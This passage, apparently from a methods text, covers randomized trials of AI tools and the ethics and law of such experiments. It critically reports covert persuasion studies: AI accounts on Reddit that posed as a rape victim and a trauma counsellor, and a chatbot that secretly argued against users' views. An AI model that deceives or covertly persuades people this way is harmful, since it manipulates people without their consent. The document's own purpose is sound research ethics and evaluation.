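The time savings are self-reported, so part of the gap may come from workers who overestimate them. Much of the evidence predates current systems. More recent figures are more favourable but inconclusive. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey from June 2026 in which 56 per cent of workers who used AI said they completed more work. Those who did not complete more most often blamed the extra time spent reviewing. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), output per worker is rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. Neither source has a control group, and output per worker can also rise because a firm closes its least productive branches.

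To measure the effect on the institution, the agency would have to randomize whole offices and record completed claims, waiting times and cost per claim. If it randomized caseworkers within an office, those with the assistant could do better only because they got the scarce medical reports before their colleagues.

### Skills and habits

People's skills may change too slowly for a short trial to detect, and performance with AI can improve while performance without it gets worse. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results in the short term, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often. In a university trial that Lobentanzer cites, students who had studied with ChatGPT scored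 57.5 per cent on a surprise test 45 days later, while the others scored 68.5 per cent.

The effect on skills seems to depend on the tool's design. In a field experiment described by Mukundan and colleagues, nearly a thousand high-school students took part, and those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but worse than the control group once they no longer had it. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this harm. Studying also differs from working, and the call-centre agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study seemed to have learned from their assistant. An employer therefore can't assume that skills will improve or that they will decline.

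Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend a way to measure such changes. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over repeated use. Their proposal compares people with different histories of access at the same moment. Here are invented results for the agency in the third month of a trial:

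| History | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Claims in month 3, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had it | Without | Without | 40 |
| Just started | Without | With | 41 |
| Always had it | With | With | 43 |
| Just stopped | With | Without | 38 |

The immediate effect is 41 − 40 = 1 claim, the gain from using the assistant for the first time. The habituation effect is 43 − 41 = 2 claims, the further gain from being used to it. An ordinary trial would estimate only their sum, the global effect of 3 claims. The skilling effect is 38 − 40 = −2 claims, so people who lose the assistant do worse than if they had never had it.

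Separating these effects can help an employer decide what to change. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need practice before they use the tool on real claims. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, users may have started to accept bad advice or ignore good advice, and interviews could help the employer find out which.

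Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. Each comparison uses only part of the sample, which makes the estimates less precise. If the agency put 250 caseworkers in each row of the table, the standard error of each effect would be 0.89 claims, and the trial could reliably detect only a skilling effect of 2.5 claims or more. Adjusting for last quarter's output would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 1.7 claims.

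As with the judges and their risk scores, randomizing each decision separately gives a biased estimate when habits matter. Suppose an algorithm chooses correctly between two options 80 per cent of the time, and constant exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it than on first use. A long trial that shows the advice for half of all decisions misses half of this increase, or 10 points. Following the advice instead of choosing the other option adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct decisions on average, so the trial underestimates the effect on accuracy by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

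Even so, the double wedge was not always more accurate overall. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, where users came to rely more on the algorithm, the double wedge needed at least 175 decision-makers to have a smaller typical error than randomizing decisions if habits were strong, and at least 3,678 if they were weak. Where users came to ignore the algorithm, the double wedge usually did worse. But randomizing decisions can't separate habituation from skilling without further assumptions. The recommendations also assume an algorithm that stays the same and recommends a single action. Language models don't fit that description, although Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same concepts apply.

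### Surrogate outcomes

An agency that can't wait years for a result may use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. For example, it might use the share of decisions that pass a supervisor's check in the first week to estimate the share that will survive appeals over the next year. The two will probably correlate, but correlation alone doesn't make the first a reliable substitute for the second.

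Let S be the surrogate, Y the final outcome and Z the treatment. The standard condition is

E[Y | S, Z] = E[Y | S].

Among decisions with the same result on the supervisor's check, the same share must survive with and without the assistant. The check must pick up every way the assistant affects survival.

Suppose that without the assistant, 80 per cent of decisions pass the check. Of those that pass, 95 per cent survive the year, and of those that fail, 60 per cent do. Overall, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88 per cent survive. With the assistant, 90 per cent pass. If the condition holds, the survival rates for passing and failing decisions stay the same, and overall survival should rise to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5 per cent. But the assistant may write so fluently that supervisors miss more mistakes, and only 90 per cent of passing decisions survive. Overall survival then falls from 88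 per cent to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 87 per cent, even though the surrogate, the pass rate, has improved.

Medicine has had the same problem, with much worse consequences. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

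The condition is hard to check even in a trial that measures both S and Y. Decisions that pass with the assistant may concern different kinds of claims from those that pass without it, so the comparison is no longer randomized. Better evidence would come from a series of past trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Few such series exist for AI, and a relationship that held for an old model could fail for a new one that writes more persuasively. The agency can reduce this risk by following a random sample of decisions for the full year.

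### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose 1,000 people use a system in a trial and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true risk per person is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest risk that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent.

When no events occur among n people, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A risk of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 cases among a million users, so seeing no events in a trial of 1,000 people is little reassurance for a large service.

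It takes far more people to show that a system increases a harm that also happens without it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 in the control group and the system doubles it. For the usual 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

2.8² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

people. Even then, the experimenter would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

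The agency could get closer to this number by counting claims, since 500 caseworkers decide roughly 240,000 claims in twelve weeks. But someone would have to identify the few dozen serious errors among them, and errors by the same caseworker are not independent. At 480 claims per caseworker, an intraclass correlation of only 0.001 would raise the required number of claims by almost half.

Experimenters can also recruit people at higher risk. If the harm affects 1 in 100 of them without the system, detecting a doubling takes about 2,300 people per group, a hundredth of the earlier number. The result may not hold for everyone else, and putting vulnerable people in such a trial raises ethical questions. Experimenters can also count near misses, which are more common than the harm itself, but these are surrogates and must meet the same condition.

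Rarer harms are mostly left to monitoring, which can find individual cases but is open to selection bias when a harm has other causes. Suppose a million people use a benefits chatbot, and 1 in 10,000 similar people who don't use it lose their home each year. At that rate, about 100 users would lose their home in a year. If monitors find 200, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the chatbot may not be the cause either, because people already close to eviction may be more likely to ask a chatbot about benefits.

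A supplier with a hundred million users could settle the question by randomly giving the old version to 235,000 of them and a new version to another 235,000, together less than half a per cent of its users. This would compare the two versions, but it wouldn't measure the effect of either against having no chatbot. The supplier would also have to find out who lost their home, which chat logs seldom record.

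## Ethical and legal limits on randomizing

A supplier that randomly assigns 470,000 people to one of two versions of a chatbot, and then counts how many lose their homes, is experimenting on them, and most would never know. Unlike the plots of wheat in farm experiments, people have interests and a right to refuse, so a trial on them needs a moral justification as well as a good design.

In the United States, research ethics largely follows the Belmont Report. A national commission published it in 1979, after the scandal of the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Ethics reviewers commonly ask four things about a trial:

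- Do the participants understand what it involves, agree freely and know that they can leave (informed consent)?
- Are the risks as low as the design allows, and reasonable given what the trial could teach?
- Is the selection fair, or do the burdens fall on people who are easy to reach or can't say no?
- Is there real uncertainty about which group will do better (equipoise)?

Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that uncertainty about which treatment is better should be judged across the community of experts. A doctor who leans toward one treatment can still take part in a trial if informed colleagues disagree.

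### Withholding a system that may help

Suppose the benefits agency's managers are sure that the assistant helps each caseworker correctly decide two more claims a week. By that estimate, withholding it from 500 caseworkers for eight weeks would mean 500 × 2 × 8 = 8,000 fewer correct decisions. Most of the harm would fall on claimants, who have not been asked whether they accept it.

But the managers may be wrong. Experts expected AI to speed up experienced developers, but in METR's 2025 trial it slowed them down. Equipoise also depends on the overall balance of outcomes. Even if an assistant certainly saves time, it might cause more claims to be wrongly refused, so it is still uncertain whether claimants are better off with it. The uncertainty ends when good trials in similar settings agree on the outcomes that matter.

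A trial that can't answer its question is hard to justify even if it is harmless. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, argue that field experiments affect their participants directly, so researchers owe them a rigorous design. A trial too small to detect a plausible effect may waste the effort of everyone in it. They also recommend running a small pilot first, so that any unexpected failure of the system affects few people.

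### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Equipoise does little to justify a trial when researchers suspect that a system harms people and want to measure how much. The justification then has to come from consent, low risk and the value of the answer.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise or lower belief. Corrections afterwards reversed the increase. Participants' mock social media posts also changed little after the model had argued for a conspiracy, which suggests that they would not have spread it much. Both results make the risk look acceptable in hindsight, but an ethics committee has to judge the risk before a trial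 begins.

Two experiments on voters used other safeguards. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI and fully debriefed them. They also randomized the direction of persuasion so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall, though this does less to protect individual voters whose minds the chatbot changed than it does to protect an election.

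Researchers sometimes hide a detail from people who know they are in a study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the products were sponsored. The worst likely outcome was that a participant would choose a less suitable book.

Researchers can often avoid adding to the harm by randomizing a remedy. If they suspect that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, they can offer a random half of existing heavy users a daily time limit. The trial doesn't increase anyone's chatbot use but, like paying people to stop, it measures the effect of cutting down rather than starting.

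### Facebook's altered news feeds

In one week of January 2012, Facebook ran two experiments that changed what 689,003 users saw from their friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). One experiment showed users fewer positive posts and the other fewer negative posts. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. Each targeted post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out whenever a user loaded the feed. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

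When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Only a very large trial could detect an effect that small. Seeing fewer negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction.

In Facebook's experiment on users' moods, the researchers treated acceptance of the company's data use policy as informed consent. Hardly any users could have understood from the policy that Facebook might hide their friends' good news to see whether their own mood got worse. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had no access to individual users' data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out. Swissinfo reports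 that Facebook defended the study's importance but admitted it had handled the study in the wrong way.

The small average effect of Facebook's news feed experiment is a reasonable defence against the charge that it was too risky, though it is little evidence of how the experiment affected users who were already depressed. It does not justify the lack of consent. Facebook could have asked a few million users whether they would join studies of the news feed and given them the details later. Those who agreed might have differed from other users, but randomizing among them would still have allowed a fair comparison.

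### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell its users or moderators what they were doing.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomized conditions. In the first, language models received only the user's post. In the second, they also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winning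 reply for harmful content.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI in the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison between AI and people was not randomized. The team chose which posts the AI would answer, leaving out any that needed recent knowledge, and did not randomly assign any posts to get human replies instead. The team also discarded posts that later disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478.

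The randomized comparison shows almost nothing about the effect of using personal details. With about 160 posts in each condition, the difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. The researchers profiled people without their knowledge to study a question their sample was too small to answer.

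Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the experiment's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the experiment's comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43 per cent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

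The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the insights important. The researchers then decided not to publish.

Ethics review did not prevent the undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit. Swissinfo reports that the faculty's ethics committee had reviewed four studies, of which this was the only one with AI bots. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the committee's recommendations were not binding. The university told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the committee would review such studies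 more strictly and coordinate with online communities.

The researchers' main defence was that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. This has some merit, because full disclosure can change the effect a researcher wants to measure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment in which telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, cut its effect on their opinions from 12.6 to 6.3 percentage points. A simpler label made little difference.

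The researchers had alternatives to deceiving strangers. They could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are glad to help researchers who approach them first. If the moderators would have refused, that was a reason not to run the experiment. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method measures persuasion less directly, but it doesn't deceive users into arguing with a fictional rape survivor.

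### Eight weeks with a stealth persuader

A later trial tested covert persuasion outside the public forum (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

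The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, so the stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero unless adjusting for earlier views greatly reduced that error. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because people outside a study don't have to sit through a chatbot's political argument.

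The Zurich team and Velez and colleagues both concealed persuasion, but participants in the Velez trial used a chatbot built for the study, and the researchers had recorded their views beforehand. In that arrangement, researchers can tell people when they join that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end, and then explain it to everyone. The abstract does not report what participants agreed to or whether they were debriefed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the researchers took these steps. In a proper debriefing, researchers would tell each participant which policy the chatbot had discussed and whether it had argued for or against it, and would let them withdraw their data.

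The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed people in both directions, which limits any overall shift in opinion. Such research can have benefits to weigh against the concealment. Without this trial, a regulator might have taken the 21 points as the measure of the threat.

### Objecting to a test of two acceptable policies

The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks much of the outrage about experiments is confused, and calls the confusion the "A/B illusion". Few people object when a company or hospital introduces policy A or policy B for everyone without evidence that it works. If it instead assigns half the people to each policy to test them, people complain that it is treating them as guinea pigs. Yet nobody in the experiment gets anything worse than what the institution could have imposed on everyone.

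*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of a list of safety precautions. The director either prints the list on the back of every doctor's badge, hangs it on posters in the procedure rooms, or randomly assigns patients to one of the two methods and then adopts the better one. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone. The effect was as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals.

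Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation in 2019. Most participants had rated only one option, so the averages came from different people. Suppose everybody dislikes one of the two policies, but they disagree about which, and everybody rates an experiment as low as the policy they like less:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 5 | 3 | 3 |
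| The other half | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky and colleagues found across six studies of corporate experiments that people rated an experiment no worse than its worst condition. An experiment can still have a lower average rating than any of its conditions, even if nobody objects to experiments as such, because people may disagree about which condition is worst.

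Heck, Chabris and colleagues replied in 2020 with five preregistered studies in which each of 1,955 people rated both policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of experiments that compared two policies they approved of, which the averaging explanation can't account for. The dispute continued with Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis's 2023 paper, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, which Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli answered with *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*. Most plausibly, the aversion is real but depends heavily on the scenario and on how researchers ask about it.

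The aversion may not be a mistake. Some people may reasonably believe that a competent director should already know which method is better. Others may accept a bad policy as an honest error but object to being used so that someone else can learn something. These reasons are hard to tell apart using ratings of short invented stories.

Meyer's argument also assumes that both policies are acceptable and that the institution has the authority to impose either. Both assumptions hold for the benefits agency if it compares two versions of an assistant. The second fails on Reddit, where the Zurich researchers had no authority to impose AI comments on anybody. Facebook controlled its feed, but users probably would not have accepted a permanent feed that hid their friends' good news.

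### Consent when whole offices are randomized

When the agency randomizes offices to deal with spillovers, consent becomes harder to obtain. A caseworker can't easily opt out of software that her whole office uses, and a claimant can't choose which office handles the claim.

The Ottawa Statement, the 2012 guidelines by Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues for trials that randomize whole groups, allows a manager to permit an office to take part but not to consent on behalf of the people in it. Researchers still need participants' consent unless an ethics committee finds that requiring it would make the trial infeasible and that the trial poses no more than minimal risk. The same rules apply to a head teacher who enrolls a school or a director who enrolls a hospital.

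Caseworkers may also feel unable to refuse their employer. The agency can reduce this pressure by letting them decline surveys, interviews and the use of their individual records, and by having outside researchers keep the names of those who decline.

If caseworkers decide whether to share their records after they know their office's assignment, their choices can bias the trial. Suppose everyone in the offices with the assistant agrees, and they average 42 claims. In the control offices, a quarter of caseworkers refuse. Those who refuse average 34 claims and the rest average 42, so the trial estimates no effect. But the control offices' true average is 40, which means the assistant adds two claims. The agency should ask for consent before it draws lots, or use office totals that don't depend on individual consent.

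Trials also affect people who never joined. In the Danish trial of job-search advice, treated people competed with others for the same vacancies, and in the Sichuan hospital trial the researchers did not tell physicians that some patients had been offered a chatbot. Researchers cannot get consent from everyone who might lose a vacancy, but they can count these people's losses when they weigh the risks, consult groups that represent them, and measure what happens to them. The agency could put a notice on its website, let claimants ask for a decision without AI, and keep appeals open. If 5 per cent of claimants asked for a decision without AI, the intention-to-treat effect would shrink by only about 5 per cent.

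### The law in the United States

The main American rules are the federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which cover research on people that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An institutional review board must normally approve the study and ensure that participants consent. The board can waive consent if, among other things, the risk is minimal, the research would not be practicable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

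Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements. One exemption covers brief and harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part. Researchers may deceive participants only if they have first agreed to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. A second exemption covers federal projects that evaluate public benefit programmes, which could include a trial at a federal benefits agency.

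A private company that tests its own product with its own money is usually outside the Common Rule, which is why Facebook needed no review board. But the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of medical products, including some AI software, regardless of who funds them, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state. Universities often review their staff's research regardless of funding, but the Cornell decision showed that this review can be avoided if a company runs the experiment itself and gives the researchers the results. The law therefore puts more obstacles in front of university researchers than companies, even when the company's experiment involves far more people.

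### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by their risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the agency's assistant would probably be on it. Article 60 lets developers test systems from that list in real-world conditions before they go on the market. As the EU adopted it in 2024, its main conditions are these:

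- The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority, gets its approval and registers the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving reasons and have their personal data deleted.
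- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- After a serious incident, the developer reports it and fixes the problem at once, or suspends the test.

Article 61 requires that people learn, before taking part, the test's nature, aims, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for an AI decision to be reversed. The developer must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Developers may test without consent only in law enforcement, and only if asking for it would prevent the test, the test does not harm the participants, and the developer deletes their data afterwards.

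These rules would prohibit secret tests like the one on Reddit for any system they cover, but they don't forbid random assignment. The time limit constrains field trials more, because an outcome that takes a year to appear, such as a successful appeal, barely fits within it. It is also unclear who counts as a participant when a caseworker uses the assistant on somebody else's claim. The protections would make little sense if they left out the claimant, who bears the consequences of the decision.

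Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market. If the agency randomizes access to an assistant it could lawfully buy anyway, it follows the Act's ordinary rules and data-protection law, under which employees' consent is often invalid because they can't freely refuse. The Act also bans some manipulative systems, whether or not they are part of an experiment.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the AI Act to postpone most duties for high-risk systems and extend real-world testing under Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. EU legislators negotiated over the package in 2026, so anyone planning a trial should work from the current consolidated text.

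### Phased rollout

Often an institution can't give everyone a system at once. Suppose the agency has enough trainers for ten offices a month. It can draw lots for the order, a design known as a stepped wedge:

| Offices | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Second ten | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Third ten | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
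| Last ten | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Every office gets the assistant, and the delay comes from the shortage of trainers. The design can also be precise because it compares each office with itself as well as with others. Suppose the agency counts one week of output each month, any two of a caseworker's results have a within-office correlation of 0.7, and offices' underlying levels stay constant. The standard error is then about 0.27 claims. If 20 offices got the assistant in month 2 and the other 20 waited until after month 5, the standard error would be about 0.36 claims.

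The price is a risk of bias. The usual analysis assumes that the assistant has its full effect immediately. Suppose it really adds one claim in an office's first month of use, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. In this schedule, an analysis that removes constant differences between offices and changes common to all of them gives the four months weights of 1, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The estimate is

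1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.5 claims,

which is lower than the true effect in any month. The negative weights arise because early adopters serve as a comparison for late ones, the problem that the call-centre study had to avoid. The trial with 20 waiting offices would correctly estimate the average of 2.5. The agency can estimate a separate effect for each month of use, but that is less precise, and by month 5 no office is left without the assistant.

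A phased rollout does not make up for a lack of equipoise. If good evidence already shows that the assistant helps, only the shortage of trainers can justify making the last offices wait. The agency also needs the power to halt the rollout, because if the assistant turns out to do harm, continuing would spread that harm to every office.

### Lotteries for scarce access

A lottery is also a fair way to share something when there isn't enough of it. In 2008, about 90,000 people signed up for roughly 10,000 places in Oregon's public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state drew names, and economists then compared the winners with the losers. With licences for only 200 of its 1,000 caseworkers, the agency could do the same. The standard error would be 0.79 claims, as calculated earlier, compared with 0.63 for equal groups. An agency that could afford 1,000 licences but buys only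 200 to create a control group can't appeal to scarcity, and has to justify withholding the other 800.

It may also be fair to give people with greater need a better chance of receiving the AI. Suppose half of the caseworkers are struggling and would average 36 claims without the assistant, while the others would average 44. The agency gives the struggling caseworkers an 80 per cent chance of a licence and the others a 20 per cent chance. Without the assistant, the licence holders would average 37.6 claims and the rest 42.4. If the assistant adds two claims, the licence holders would average 39.6, and a simple comparison with the rest would wrongly suggest that the assistant reduces output by 2.8 claims.

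To get the right answer, the agency has to compare winners and losers within each group and then average the two results. The unequal chances raise the standard error from 0.58 to 0.72 claims, because the struggling group has few losers and the other group has few winners.

### Comparing two acceptable versions

When withholding AI is unacceptable, researchers can randomize people between two versions that they would be willing to give everyone. METR did this when it assigned participants to a newer or an older model. Everyone in such a trial gets AI, and Meyer's argument applies fully.

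The trial can't show whether either version is better than no AI. Differences between versions are also likely to be smaller than the effect of having an AI. If the agency's two versions differ by half a claim a week, a simple trial needs about 12,560 caseworkers, 16 times as many as it would need to detect a difference of two claims.

### Stopping rules

Equipoise, the uncertainty about which group will do better, may disappear during a trial. Researchers therefore need a rule for stopping if early results show that one group is doing much worse. In medicine, an independent committee usually reviews the results at set times, while the people running the trial do not see them.

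Repeated looks create extra chances of a false positive. If the agency tested five times at the 5 per cent level and stopped at the first significant result, an assistant with no effect would appear to have one in about 14 per cent of trials. The O'Brien–Fleming rule prevents this by demanding very strong evidence early on. Here it is for a trial that enrols about 806 caseworkers in five equal batches:

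| Caseworkers so far | p-value needed to stop | Estimated effect needed, in claims |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | 0.000005 | 7.2 |
| 322 | 0.0013 | 3.6 |
| 484 | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| 645 | 0.023 | 1.8 |
| 806 | 0.041 | 1.4 |

A trial that uses this rule needs only about 3 per cent more people than one with a single test at the end. The larger problem is that stopping early for benefit exaggerates the effect. If the assistant really adds two claims, the estimate from a trial that stops for benefit at the second look will be at least 3.6. Stopping early also leaves less data on side effects and on particular groups of people.

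The agency can require less evidence of harm before stopping the trial. For example, it might stop if any of the five looks shows an increase in wrongly refused claims with a p-value below 0.05. This rule would stop about 7 per cent of trials in which the assistant is harmless, which may be acceptable to protect claimants. But if the harm appears only in appeals a year later, the trial will have finished before any rule could stop it, so the agency should start with a smaller trial or choose an earlier warning sign.

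### Questions that researchers should not randomize

Some questions can't be ethically or legally studied by randomizing, whatever the design. An agency can't randomly withhold a benefit or a human review that the law guarantees. A chatbot developer should not remove the crisis-line message from a random half of suicidal users to see how many come to harm, because no plausible benefit to those users balances the risk of deaths. Nor should anyone secretly test propaganda on voters shortly before an election, when there would be no time to correct it. In each case, a randomized trial may be possible for a narrower question, such as which of two crisis messages more people respond to.

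When researchers cannot randomize, they have to rely on observational methods and accept the risk of bias. Wilder and Zhou recommend treating a rollout without random assignment as an event study, which compares what happened with what would have happened if earlier trends had continued. Suppose correct decisions at the agency were already rising by half a claim a month before the assistant arrived, and the average for the six months afterwards is two claims higher than for the six months before. The trend alone would have raised the average by 6 × 0.5 = 3 claims, so the estimated effect is a loss of one claim. This estimate assumes that the trend would have continued without the assistant, so a simplified form or a new manager introduced in the same month would distort it.
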